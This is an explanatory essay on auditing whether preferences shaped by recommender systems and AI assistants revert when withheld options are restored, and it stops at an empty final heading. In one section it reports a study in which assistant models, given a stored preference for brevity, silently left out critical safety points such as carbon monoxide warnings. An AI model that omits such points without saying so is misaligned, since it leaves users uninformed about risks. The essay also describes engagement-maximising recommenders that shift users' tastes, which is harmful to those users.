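# Option-restoration audits: testing whether preferences shaped by recommender systems and AI assistants revert

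## What the audit asks and where the idea comes from

An option-restoration audit tests whether people return to their earlier preferences when they regain options that a recommender system or AI assistant had kept from them. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what appears in a news, video or shopping feed; an AI assistant answers requests in conversation. Either can change what its users want, partly by withholding some content or choices.

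A hypothetical reader opens a news app every morning. When she joined, she read mostly short items and, about three times a week, a long piece of reporting, such as an investigation into a hospital. Over a year, the feed stops showing her the long pieces because she skipped a few in a busy month and the ranking algorithm responded to her clicks. In a survey at the end of the year, she says she does not care for long reporting, and the company can cite that answer and her clicks as evidence that the feed suits her. The app then starts placing one long report near the top of her feed every day, with a note that such pieces are back. If she starts reading them again, her indifference looks like a product of the feed. If she scrolls past them, she may have discovered over the year that she prefers short items, or she may simply have formed a habit.

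### How options drop out of sight

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe the loop behind a feed. At each step the system shows a slate, meaning a list of items, and the user picks one. A rule called the policy then uses the whole history of slates and picks to produce the next slate, generally to maximise engagement. A simple policy predicts how likely the user is to engage with each candidate item and puts the highest predictions on top. Items ranked far down the list are rarely seen, because few people scroll that far. In the reader's case, a few skipped reports lower the predictions for long pieces, so the next slates contain fewer of them, she has fewer chances to pick one, and her history fills up with short items. Carroll and colleagues also point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than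 others, for instance because more content exists for them, so a system trained to maximise long-run engagement has an incentive to move users towards those tastes. Systems that consider only the user's current desires can also push people in a systematic direction. As of 2022, nobody had measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

An assistant works without a visible ranking. Suppose the same reader asks one each morning what she should know about a hospital closure. The assistant can suggest three short summaries, or leave the long investigation unmentioned. It can also condense the investigation into two paragraphs, which leaves her little reason to open the original. She never sees a list with the long report further down, so she is less likely to notice the gap than she would be in a feed. Experiments would have to test whether such omissions change what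 people want, but there are general reasons to expect some effect. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) models a person's preferences as changing during interaction with an AI system, in response both to the action the system takes and to the way it presents information, frames options and asks for input. The paper cites experiments in which people favour a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. Personalisation may narrow the reader's options further. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that an assistant that learns only from a user's past preferences gives all the weight to her past selves and none to her future ones.

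### Four definitions

An *induced preference shift* is a change in what a user wants that would not have happened, or not to the same extent, without the system. Comparing what the user wanted before and after is not enough to show one, because the reader might have lost some interest in long reporting anyway after taking a new job or having a child. Carroll and colleagues also allow for this ordinary drift, and count only departures from it as evidence about the recommender. They use a recommender that picks items at random as a stand-in for having none, and they test their method on simulated users. An audit of real people would ideally include a *never-exposed group*, users whom the auditor randomly assigns not to use the system.

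A *foreclosed option* is content or a choice that the system has removed, made unreachable, ranked too low to be seen, left unmentioned or displaced. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing, since the news app foreclosed long reporting just by following users' clicks.

*Option restoration* means making a foreclosed option available again in a way the user notices and can act on. Putting the long reports back in an archive that the reader never opens would give her access, because she could choose them, but not exposure, because she still would not have seen or tried one.

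*Reversion* is the movement of a shifted preference back towards that of comparable people who were never exposed to the system. In an invented example, the reader goes from three long reports a week to none, while comparable people without the app go from three to two. The app accounts for the gap of two reports a week, so a full reversion would take her to two. Expecting her to return to three would count the drop from three to two as an effect of the app, although it also happened to people who didn't use it.

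### The fox and the grapes

The idea that lacking an option can make people stop wanting it, and so seem to justify the lack, comes from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster. In *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, Elster (1982) argued against utilitarianism, which he took to judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. He returned to the argument in the title chapter of his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who takes wants as given finds no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he does not want them. But the fox thinks they are sour because he is convinced that he cannot have them, so his opinion is a poor argument for keeping them from him. Elster calls this way of forming wants adaptive preference formation.

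The same objection applies to the news company's evidence. Elster points out that contentment born of resignation may produce the same measurements as contentment with wants that are a person's own. Engagement figures are especially prone to this problem. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender that completely overwrote its users' preferences would still be rated as successful while they stayed engaged. A satisfied adaptive preference is therefore weak evidence that the system serves the person, because the system would collect the same data if it served her badly.

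Elster takes some trouble to separate adaptation from its neighbours, and each of them has a version in the news app:

- In precommitment, the preference comes first and causes the restriction. If the reader herself told the app to hide long pieces because she kept reading them at work, her wants did not adapt to the feed.
- In manipulation, somebody else sets out to change what a person wants. Adaptation arises inside the person, even where others profit from it.
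- In character planning, a person knowingly reshapes her own wants. The reader might notice that the long pieces have gone and resolve to enjoy the short ones.
- In wishful thinking, the person's picture of the situation changes and her valuation stays put. She might come to believe that the app has stopped commissioning good long reports, while still wanting to read good ones.
- In learning, the change comes from new information or experience. This is the hardest neighbour to tell apart from adaptation, and the one that matters most for the audit.

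Philosophers have since contested parts of Elster's account, and it does not fit feeds perfectly. The fox knows that the grapes are there and that he cannot have them. On Elster's account, the strain of wanting what one cannot get changes the preference, through something like a drive that the person is unaware of. A reader who never notices that the long reports have gone feels no such strain. Her interest may fade merely because nothing reminds her of them. An audit can be run without settling which process is at work, as long as her present preference might depend on what the feed currently leaves out.

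### Changes that reverse and changes that stay

The test for that dependence also comes from Elster's essay, which gives the example of a farm labourer who prefers to stay in the countryside even though factory work pays more. On the standard economic view, moving him to the city would make him worse off. Elster quotes the economist Amartya Sen's reply that such preferences usually reflect past experience, and that a reluctance to move need not last. Suppose the labourer moves and comes to prefer the city. According to Elster, moving him back to the farm can reverse that preference if he merely resigned himself to his surroundings, but will not by itself do so if he learned something about city life. Elster adds that a preference that comes from addiction can also be irreversible, and that further learning can overturn a preference that came from learning.

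Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, a review of Elster's work, divides preference changes into reversible and irreversible ones. He places both habit and learning on the irreversible side and notes that they look alike from the outside. His example is a farmer who once worked in the city and has gone back, full of nostalgia, to the countryside. Mongin asks whether this farmer is "an addict or an informed individual". He may have tried both lives and judged the farm better, or he may have formed an attachment to the countryside that his years in the city could not change.

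Elster counts "habituation and resignation" as reversible because he means a person growing used to his lot. Mongin uses "habit" differently, for a preference that persists because of repetition, whether or not the person learned anything. The closest concept in Elster's 1982 essay is addiction. In Mongin's terms, the reader who scrolls past the restored reports is in the same position as the farmer. She may have learned what she prefers, or she may be following a routine she formed by using the feed. Restoring the option can at best identify adaptation, and it does not distinguish habit from learning.

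Even a preference that comes back needs careful interpretation, because Elster distinguishes two things that can happen when a person's options change. She may be released from adaptation, so that her wants no longer depend on which options are available. Or she may readapt, fitting her wants to the new options as she did to the old ones. Elster tentatively proposes a condition for telling autonomous preferences from nonautonomous ones. Suppose S₁ and S₂ are two sets of available options, and P₁ and P₂ mean "strictly prefers" when S₁ or S₂ is on offer. Then there should be no pair of options x and y, available or not, for which x P₁ y and y P₂ x. A strict preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a strict preference, but a strict preference should not reverse. For example, the fox may lose interest in grapes, but that gives him no reason to reverse a preference for raspberries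 over strawberries.

Under this condition, the wording of the news app survey matters. A reader who used to prefer long reports and is now indifferent to them passes. A reader who now prefers short items fails. So would one who fully regained her preference for long reports as soon as they returned, because she may only be adapting to the new feed as she adapted to the old one.

### The audit in four steps

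Put together, these pieces give the following design.

1. Find what the system has closed off. For the news app this means establishing that long reports exist, that the reader once saw them, and that her feed no longer shows them.
2. Reopen it, so that the user notices and can act on it. Elster gives a reason for insisting on the notice. Freedom to choose otherwise rules out adaptation only if the person knows that she has that freedom.
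3. Measure the preference against comparison groups. One group keeps the feed as it was, which shows what would have happened without the restoration. A never-exposed group shows where preferences stand without the app.
4. Interpret the result, asking which of adaptation, learning and habit could have produced the pattern.

Satisfaction would be a poor measure for the third step. Elster cites a finding from *The American Soldier*, a study of the US military, that people were more frustrated with the promotion system in the services where the chances of promotion were good. One explanation he considers is that real opportunities release people from adapted wants, and they then want more than they can get. Similarly, a reader who regains access to long-form reporting may start to complain that there is too little of it, and the audit should not count that as a failure.

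The audit combines existing parts and is not an established procedure. No published study appears to run all four steps under this name, though researchers have carried out some of them separately for other purposes. Elster came close to suggesting the whole audit in two passing remarks. In one, he imagined a "policy of experimentation" that would let people try new alternatives without committing themselves, though he worried that people who grew up alternating between town and country would know more but have less character. In the other, he suggested that people prone to adaptive preferences might be detected by checking whether their preferences vary systematically with the options they have. He expected the correlation to be crude at best, because the same person may adapt at one time and not at another.

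## Finding what the system has closed off, and reopening it

Before an auditor can restore the news reader's long reports, someone has to find out why she stopped seeing them. The publisher may have stopped producing them, or the app may have hundreds but never rank one high enough for her to notice. The remedy depends on the cause, and at least five causes are worth distinguishing.

| Kind of foreclosure | Example | What restoring the option requires |
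| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed | The app deletes its archive of investigations. | Putting the reports back in the catalogue, which only the platform or publisher can do. |
| Unreachable | The app holds the reports, but nothing the reader could click or rate would bring one into her feed. | Changing the ranking model, or inserting the reports by hand. |
| Ranked out of sight | The reports sit at position 200 in her feed. | Moving them up to where she looks, and holding them there whatever she clicks. |
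| Omitted from an answer | An assistant explains a hospital closure and leaves out the investigation into it. | Getting the assistant to mention the investigation every time it is relevant. |
| Displaced by a substitute | An assistant's two-paragraph summary takes the place of the original. | Offering the original beside the summary, or withholding the summary during the test. |

Displacement is easy to miss because the original stays one tap away and any check of the catalogue will find it. An unreachable report and a badly ranked one look the same on the reader's screen, so reachability audits test for the difference.

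### Which items a user could reach

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, treat the matter as an optimisation problem. A user u has a history of ratings, rᵤ. An item i is reachable if some permitted change to that history would lead the system to recommend it. Among the changes that work, the auditor looks for the cheapest:

minimise cost(r; rᵤ) over all r in M(rᵤ), subject to i ∈ π(r)

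M(rᵤ) is the set of histories the user could produce, and π(r) is the list the system recommends to someone with history r. The cost measures how far she would have to depart from the ratings she has given, or from those the system predicts she would give. If no history in the set gets the item recommended, it is unreachable. If only histories with a very high cost do, she could reach it in principle but probably never will.

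Two percentages summarise the results. *Recourse* is the share of unseen items that a particular user can reach. *Availability* is the share of all items that at least one user can reach.

Dean and colleagues worked this out for matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each user and each item by a list of numbers, called a vector. The system predicts a rating by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. Checking every possible user is too expensive when the system recommends several items at once, so the audit takes a shortcut:

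1. Take one item and imagine its ideal user, somebody whose vector is identical to the item's own.
2. Predict that user's rating for every item in the catalogue.
3. Check whether the item makes the top of the ranking. The cut-off is the length of the recommended list plus the number of items a user may already have seen, because the system doesn't recommend those again.
4. Repeat for every item, and count those that pass.

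The count gives a lower bound on availability, since an item can fail with its ideal user and still reach somebody else.

Dean and colleagues ran the audit on models they had trained on ten million ratings of 10,681 films from the website MovieLens. By this measure, the smallest model, with 16 numbers per vector, made only about 60% of the films available to people who had seen fewer than 100 films. The two largest models, with 256 and 512 numbers, made about 99% available. The unavailable films tended to have fewer ratings and lower average ratings. This could be self-reinforcing, because films that nobody sees collect few new ratings for the next round of training.

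The smaller models, however, gave users more recourse than the larger ones when past ratings were fixed and users could only react to five new films. People with long histories had slightly less recourse than people with short ones. Five films picked at random also gave users a little more recourse than the five with the highest predicted ratings. The news reader is in much the same position, because she cannot redo a year of clicks and can only respond to what the app shows her today, which it picks by prediction.

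### From possible to probable

Many recommenders are partly random, so the same history can produce different lists. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (Curmei, Dean and Recht, 2021) therefore replaces the yes-or-no test with a probability, the chance that an item is recommended after the user makes whichever permitted change raises that chance most.

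Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, allow at most B edits to a user's history. Their version only requires the auditor to query the system, without seeing inside it. Their example is a job seeker who moves into a new industry. If suitable postings exist, and several changes to her profile and searches fail to bring them up, she cannot reach them.

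Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, wrote maximum reachability in the notation of causal inference. For one user and an item j, it is

max over f of E[ P(Aₜ₊₁ = j | do(Oₜ = f(Aₜ))) ]

Aₜ is what the system recommends at time t, and Oₜ is the user's response, such as a rating. The function f is a rule for responding to whatever appears. The "do" means that the auditor sets the response instead of just observing it. E is the average over the recommendations that might appear. The formula gives the chance that item j comes up next if the user responds in the way that most favours j.

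One step is a short time in the life of a feed, so Sharma and colleagues extended the measure in two directions. *Future-k reachability* lets the user respond strategically for k steps, while the system keeps choosing what she sees:

max over f₁, …, fₖ of E[ P(Aₜ₊ₖ = j | do(Oₜ = f₁(Aₜ)), …, do(Oₜ₊ₖ₋₁ = fₖ(Aₜ₊ₖ₋₁))) ]

*Past-k reachability* measures how likely the system would be to recommend item j now if a user had rated her last k recommendations differently, with those recommendations held fixed. In their example, a user sees almost nothing but cat videos. If cooler reactions to cats would have given her a more varied feed today, the narrowness reflects her own behaviour, and they see no violation of her agency. They do see a violation if she now starts watching dog videos and the feed still shows only cats.

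That verdict is about control, whereas an option-restoration audit tests whether closing an option changed what the user wants. High past reachability helps explain how the option closed, but it is little help in answering that question. The news reader would score well on past reachability because she could have kept the long reports by reading them, yet her interest may still have faded because they went away.

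### One reader, three items

In an invented example, the app has three items for the reader: a short item, a long report and a mid-length explainer. It stores two numbers about her tastes, 4 for brevity and 2 for depth. The short item's score is her brevity number, the long report's is her depth number, and the explainer's is the average of the two. If she re-rates three old articles, her depth number rises to 3. If she re-rates ten, it rises to 4 and her brevity number drops to 3.

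Suppose the app always shows the item with the highest score, which is currently the short item. Reaching the long report takes ten edits. The explainer is unreachable because its score is an average of two other items' scores, and an average can never be higher than both of the numbers that went into it. Dean and colleagues proved more generally that a system that recommends one item at a time can never recommend an item whose vector lies between those of other items.

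Now suppose the app picks at random, with better odds for higher scores. Sharma and colleagues use a standard rule for this, called softmax:

P(item j) = exp(β·sⱼ) / Σₗ exp(β·sₗ)

Here sⱼ is the score of item j, the sum runs over all the items, and β sets how closely the choice follows the scores. A high β means little randomness. The chances of seeing the long report are as follows.

| Edits | Short item's score | Explainer's score | Long report's score | Chance of the long report, β = 0.8 | Chance of the long report, β = 5 |
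| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 3 | 2 | 12% | 0.0045% |
| Three | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 21% | 0.6% |
| Ten | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 47% | 92% |

If the reader can make ten edits, she does better with little randomness, because she can push the report to the top, and the app then shows it almost every time. If she can make only three, she does far better with a lot of randomness. Randomness also gives the explainer a one-in-three chance of being picked whenever all the scores are equal, while a strict ranking would never single it out.

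The example helps explain a puzzling result from Sharma and colleagues, who tested the effect of randomness using MovieLens ratings. They measured *lift*, an item's chance of being recommended after the best possible edits to the last five ratings, divided by its chance before. At β = 5 they found several lifts of around a thousand. At β = 0.8, where recommendations were more random, most lifts were barely above 1 and the highest were around ten. Lift was therefore larger with less randomness, yet they conclude that more randomness increases reachability.

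The measurements support the claim about larger gains, but lift can mislead. In the invented case, three edits multiply the reader's chance of seeing the long report by 137 at β = 5 and by only 1.7 at β = 0.8, yet the reader at β = 5 still has almost no chance of seeing it. An auditor who cares about what people will see should report the probability as well as the ratio.

All of these measures describe what a user could do if she tried. A reader who has lost interest in long reports will not re-rate ten articles to get them back, so the auditor has to restore them for her.

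### What an assistant leaves out

An auditor can test an assistant by asking it the same question twice, changing only what it has stored about the user, and comparing the answers. Item-by-item testing isn't possible because an assistant has no fixed catalogue.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, November 2026) did this for 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money, law and safety. Each scenario has a few saved facts about the user, a question, and two or three critical points the user needs to hear. In one, a storm has cut the power, and the user asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. The saved facts include an attached garage, and a good answer warns about carbon monoxide.

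Cahyono tested five inexpensive models, with two other models as judges, and counted a point as missing only if both judges found it absent. Every model left out more when its memory included a single line about the user preferring short, simple answers. Between 78% and 96% of the answers with a critical omission gave the user no sign that anything was missing. In a further test with stronger cues, the memory also described the user as anxious, and the user asked the assistant to keep it simple. Cahyono tried two remedies under these conditions. The first was an instruction never to leave out information that could change the decision, and to tell the user if the answer omitted details. The second had the model list one to three must-know points before seeing the user's profile, then write a simple answer that had to include them.

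| Share of answers missing a critical point | Neutral memory | Stored preference for short answers | Stronger cues | Stronger cues, with instruction | Stronger cues, key points listed first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 26% | 26% | 17% |
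| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

The instruction mostly led the models to disclose gaps. Silent omissions fell to between 2% and 8% of answers, but much of the missing content was still left out. Listing the key points first restored more of it in four of the five models. By these figures, it undid between about 40% and 75% of the increase in missing content over neutral memory, and no model fully returned to the neutral-memory level. A user who reads that there is more to ask about knows that an option exists, but she may still not know what it is.

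Answers written under a stored cue missed a critical point 14 percentage points more often than the others, mostly because they were shorter. At the same length, the difference was only 3 points. Short answers can still include the critical point. With the short-answer preference in memory, Gemini answered the generator question in 23 words and told the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors.

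The stored preference also produced displacement. Twenty of the scenarios were choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as whether to take the train or fly with two young children. With neutral memory, the models almost never picked an option without setting out the trade-off. With the short-answer preference, Gemini did so in 38% of answers, DeepSeek in 33% and GPT-6 Luna in 3%. Some of the models also picked up a similar preference, which the user hadn't stated, from a web page the user had asked them to summarise, and the effects were larger.

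This method finds omissions well, but it has limits. One AI model wrote the scenarios, another checked them, and the only human reviewer was Cahyono, who is not an expert in the subjects covered. Comparing two answers also cannot reveal points missing from both. Cahyono measured what the answers contained, not how they affected people. When another model played the user and made a plan from each answer, its plans were hardly worse after the incomplete ones, perhaps because it could fill the gaps from its own knowledge. Whether human readers can do the same, and whether they come to want different things, remains untested.

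### Access is not exposure

After the auditor finds the missing option and restores it, people can still ignore it for years if they don't know what it is worth, so checking whether they take it up is not enough.

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports a field experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing. The Chinese government blocks many foreign news sites, and Chen and Yang gave a randomly chosen group of the students 18 months of free access to software that gets around the block. They also encouraged some of this group to visit foreign news sites over four months. According to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, the encouragement began with newsletters that introduced the sites and continued with news quizzes that paid small rewards.

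Access alone did very little. Nearly half of the students who got the tool without encouragement never used it, and fewer than 5% used it to read foreign news. This doesn't seem to be because students ignore free offers. *媒體審查真的有助於威權統治嗎* (2021), a Chinese-language blog post, reproduces a passage of the study reporting that 86% of students offered a free video streaming account, through the same channels and at the same time, activated it within a week.

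Students who received encouragement went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, according to SCCEI, and they kept reading after the rewards stopped. About 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the experiment ended. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated the value of the foreign news, and Yang said in a research highlight from the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look."

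Auditors who offered only access would have found almost no demand and might have concluded that the students' indifference was their settled preference. The news reader also needs to see the long reports in her feed, and probably to read a few.

However, encouragement can also create new preferences. The students in Beijing learned more about events that domestic media had censored, trusted the foreign outlets more, and became more sceptical of their government. Most had probably never read foreign news regularly, so their new habit was not a return to an earlier preference. Similarly, an app that spends four months urging someone to read investigations may create an interest she never had. The notice might also make the reports attractive just because the app had held them back.

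The auditor can partly fix this by varying access and encouragement separately. SCCEI reports that the researchers also encouraged some students in the control group, who had no free tool. In the news app, the auditor could promote long reports to comparable people whose feeds had never dropped such reports. If those people also start to read more of them, the promotion explains at least part of the change, and the auditor should subtract that part before crediting the rest to the reopened option.

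### How long a feed holds on to the past

A recommender that has learned from a year of clicks retains what it learned when the auditor changes a setting. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a viewer starts watching different videos. They used bots, automated accounts that replayed the viewing histories of people in a large panel of US desktop users.

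To study the adjustment, the researchers took 44 histories with heavy far-right viewing. Some bots watched 30 videos from such a history and others watched 120. The bots then switched to the history of a viewer of moderate, mainstream content. The researchers recorded what YouTube recommended in the sidebar next to each video and on the homepage.

The sidebar adjusted within roughly 30 videos, regardless of how long a history the bot had built up. The homepage's average recommendation also became politically neutral after about 30 videos, but a small share of far-right videos kept appearing until the end of a 90-video test. The homepage changed more gradually for bots with the longer far-right history. A user's history can therefore affect different parts of one product for different lengths of time, and an auditor who checks only the sidebar would declare the restoration complete too early.

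These bots in effect ran a simple reachability test on a live platform. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried one change of behaviour on YouTube itself, whereas Sharma and colleagues search for the best possible response on a fixed set of film ratings. The figure of 30 videos should be treated with some caution, because the bots squeezed months of viewing into two or three days and the results are from early 2023.

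Another of their experiments separates the platform's influence from the viewer's. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One bot then watched what that person had watched next, while the other three followed simple rules, such as always taking the top sidebar recommendation. On average, the rule-following bots ended up with less partisan videos than the real viewers had chosen, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. So the recommender was not pushing people toward more partisan videos, at least after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. An auditor should not assume that when a feed shows a lot of something, the recommender is the cause.

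The bots changed their behaviour completely and at once, and the recommendations followed. But a news reader whose taste has already shifted will keep clicking short items, so her feed won't adjust. If the app brings back the long reports and she skips the first two, an ordinary ranking algorithm will start to rank them lower again. The auditor would then be measuring her response to an option that disappeared halfway through the test. To avoid this, the app has to keep the reports in place for a fixed period regardless of her clicks, and the auditor has to log what she actually saw.

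Some traces also remain outside the ranking algorithm. On X, for example, accounts people followed while using the algorithmic feed still appear in their feed after they switch off the algorithm.

### Resets and stated interests

Platforms already offer tools that appear to restore options, and the simplest is a reset. Between experiments, Hosseinmardi and colleagues cleared the watch history of their bots' YouTube accounts, and the first recommendations afterwards showed no sign of the topics the bots had watched before. This is evidence that a reset can work, although it was a by-product of the study and covers only bots on one platform.

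A reset erases the user's record but doesn't necessarily bring back an option. The reader would get a newcomer's feed, and newcomers may not see long reports either, particularly if the reports are unpopular overall. The same objection applies to a feed without profiling, which some users have a legal right to. A reset also erases what the app had learned about the other items she was happy with, so a change in her reading afterwards could come from losing those items. As an improvement, Dean and colleagues suggest choosing the first items that a new user rates partly for how much of the catalogue they put within reach.

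Interest editing is more precise. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta that infers a user's interests, displays some of them in plain language, and lets the user add or suppress entries. On Instagram it appears under names such as "Your Algorithm". The system stores the user's edits separately from its inferences, so later inference cannot overwrite them.

Additions take effect quickly. On the day that Instagram users declared new interests, they received a matching video for 79.6% of them on average, counting only users who went on to watch more than ten videos. Guo and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment in which they switched off parts of the system one after another and measured how far same-day delivery fell:

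- Removing the ranking boosts for newly added interests cost 8.7 percentage points.
- Removing the reserved places near the top of the feed cost another 11.1 points.
- Removing the dedicated search for matching videos cost another 13.7 points.

With all of these gone, delivery was 33.5 points lower, though many users still received a matching video by chance. The size of each drop depends on the order of removal, but the pattern fits the distinction between unreachable and badly ranked options. Boosting an item's rank has no effect if the item never enters the pool of candidates, and even in the pool, it may still need a guaranteed place. An auditor restoring long reports will probably need all three.

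Suppression is less complete. Suppressed interests were 11.8% less likely to reappear on the same day when a method also demoted similar videos than when the existing filter worked alone. This matters when the auditor needs to remove a substitute, such as the short items that replaced the long reports.

Users liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched a declared interest and 9.90% of their other recommendations, but they were slightly more likely to skip the matching videos within three seconds and spent 10% less time on them. Guo and colleagues did not randomise this comparison. Neither it nor the delivery experiment tested whether an earlier preference came back.

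Another weakness of the tool for an audit is that it relies on users to name what is missing, and people who type in a new interest already want it. The audit is about people like the reader who has stopped caring about investigations, and she will not add them to her list. The auditor would therefore have to add the interest for a random selection of consenting users, tell them about it, and keep it in place long enough for them to try the reports.

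## Measuring the preference and computing how far it reverts

Suppose the app has kept long reports near the top of the reader's feed for two months. Whether the auditor finds that her old interest has returned depends partly on how it is measured, because a survey, a click log and a test with a fixed set of articles can produce different results for the same person.

### What people state and what they click

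People's *stated preferences* are what they say they like, and their *revealed preferences* are what we infer they like from what they do. The news company's survey and click log gave the same result, but stated and revealed preferences often differ.

In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) used six months of logs from a mobile news app to compare the categories users had selected as interesting with the three categories each user clicked most. Park measured the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of categories on both lists divided by the number on either. A user who selects politics, health and sport but mostly clicks on politics, crime and celebrities has one category in common out of five, an overlap of 0.2. The average over 698 users was 0.23. When Park matched users with other people's selections at random, the average was 0.16, so people's own selections fitted their clicks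 only somewhat better than a stranger's did.

The low average makes the gap between selected and clicked categories look larger than it is. For 77% of users, the category they clicked most was one they had selected, compared with 62% under the random matching. Having few clicks also lowers the overlap score. Someone who selected five categories and opened only one article cannot score above 0.2. The average was 0.30 among the 302 users with at least five clicks and 0.31 among those with at least ten. Low click counts therefore explain part of the gap, but much of it remains among users with more clicks.

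Clicks are also an incomplete measure of preference. Park's logs record that a user opened an article, but not whether she read it. Park could compare about two-thirds of the clicks with a recommendation list from the same day, and only 11% of those were on articles in that list. Headline modules accounted for 65% of clicks, so an auditor who restored long reports only in the recommendation list could miss where users make most of their choices.

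A stated preference may be closer to what a person endorses. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 young Americans who often engaged with low-quality posts although they said they wanted high-quality information. The participants blamed feeds that rank by engagement. Kim and colleagues chose people because they had this gap, so the study can't show how common it is. People may also tell a researcher what sounds respectable, such as an interest in hospital investigations rather than gossip.

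Stated interests predict choices to some extent. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with 585 people, a stated interest in a topic raised the odds of choosing a post on it by about 40%. That would turn a 10% chance of being chosen into about 13.5%. Because stated interests and choices are only loosely connected, an auditor should name the main measure before the test begins. Otherwise the auditor could too easily report whichever one changed.

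### Clicks in a feed that keeps learning

Another problem with clicks inside the app is that the feed responds to them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in 2022, the platform gave a small ranking boost to videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied to a random tenth of users between 1 and 5 a.m., until one of the videos appeared in their feed. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

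Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. Because it rarely showed them any, it had little data on whether they liked it. Their reactions to the boosted videos supplied that data, and the system then showed them more celebrity content. On this account, the system changed more than the users' tastes did.

The same thing could happen in the news app. While the auditor holds the long reports in place, the app collects clicks on them and may start to add more of its own. The reader would then click on long reports more often because she sees more of them, even if she wants them no more than before. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that it is hard to tell from the log alone whether a system has learned about its users, the users have changed,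 or the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. Carroll and colleagues deal with this by inferring preferences from clicks with a model of how users choose, so the results are only as good as the model.

More activity can even be a sign of a worse product. When a search engine's results get worse, people search more at first, but more of them eventually leave, according to *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*.

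### A menu the recommender did not rank

An auditor can avoid these problems by measuring outside the feed. The auditor shows every group the same set of articles, chosen without the recommender, and observes what people pick. For the news app, this common menu might have 20 headlines, ten of them for long reports, each with its reading time. Each person sees them in a different random order, because people favour whatever is at the top of a list, and picks five to read. Since the options are the same, any difference between groups has to come from the people.

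Recommender researchers collect similar data to test new systems. A platform's logs are biased for this purpose because they mostly contain reactions to items that the platform chose to show. *KuaiRand* (2022) describes several datasets that reduce this bias. For two of them, Yahoo! and Coat, people rated randomly selected items on a scale of 1 to 5. A third, OpenBandit, records clicks on groups of three items, some of which a random rule had picked, but it leaves out user identities, so researchers can't follow a person's choices over time. Kim and colleagues came closer to what an audit needs by collecting behaviour and stated preference on the same material. Their participants all used one mock feed of eight posts and also had ten coins to allocate.

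A menu shows only what people pick when the option is in front of them and they are asked to choose. The reader might pick two long reports from the menu but open only short items on the train, where she chooses largely by habit. Reporting her menu choices alongside her clicks during the restoration would at least show any such difference.

### Displayed ratings pull people's own ratings

The menu also has to leave out the app's predictions of what people will like. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on how a recommender's predicted rating affects people's own ratings. In two of them, participants rated a television programme immediately after watching it. Their ratings moved towards the prediction they had seen, in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted it. The effect also depended on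 how reliable people believed the system to be, so they were not just responding to an arbitrary number.

Later work confirmed the finding and measured its size. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, a 2022 review by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, reports that adding one star to the displayed prediction on a five-star scale raises people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars. The effect appears for films, television, songs and jokes. An extra star also raised the prices participants offered for songs by almost 20%, even though they had to listen to a sample first.

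Redesigning the display helps only a little. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that graphical ratings influenced people's own ratings less than numerical ones did, but no design removed the effect. The review cites *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings*, which found that lists of top picks without predicted ratings had no detectable effect on later ratings.

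Recommendations can steer choices even without ratings. Köcher, Jugovac and colleagues (2019), in *New Hidden Persuaders*, found that a recommendation can act as an anchor for the features people look for in a product. According to a summary from TU Dortmund (2019), people pay more attention to products that resemble the recommended one, and so choose them more often. The common menu should therefore show neither scores nor recommendations.

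It is less clear what to do about ratings that people saw earlier, in the feed. The 2022 review notes that few studies have looked beyond the immediate anchoring effect, and suggests testing after delays of a day to a month. If the effect fades within a day, it cannot matter much to an audit that measures after two months. But if it lasts for weeks, some of the apparent reversion may be the effect wearing off.

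### Changed beliefs and changed tastes

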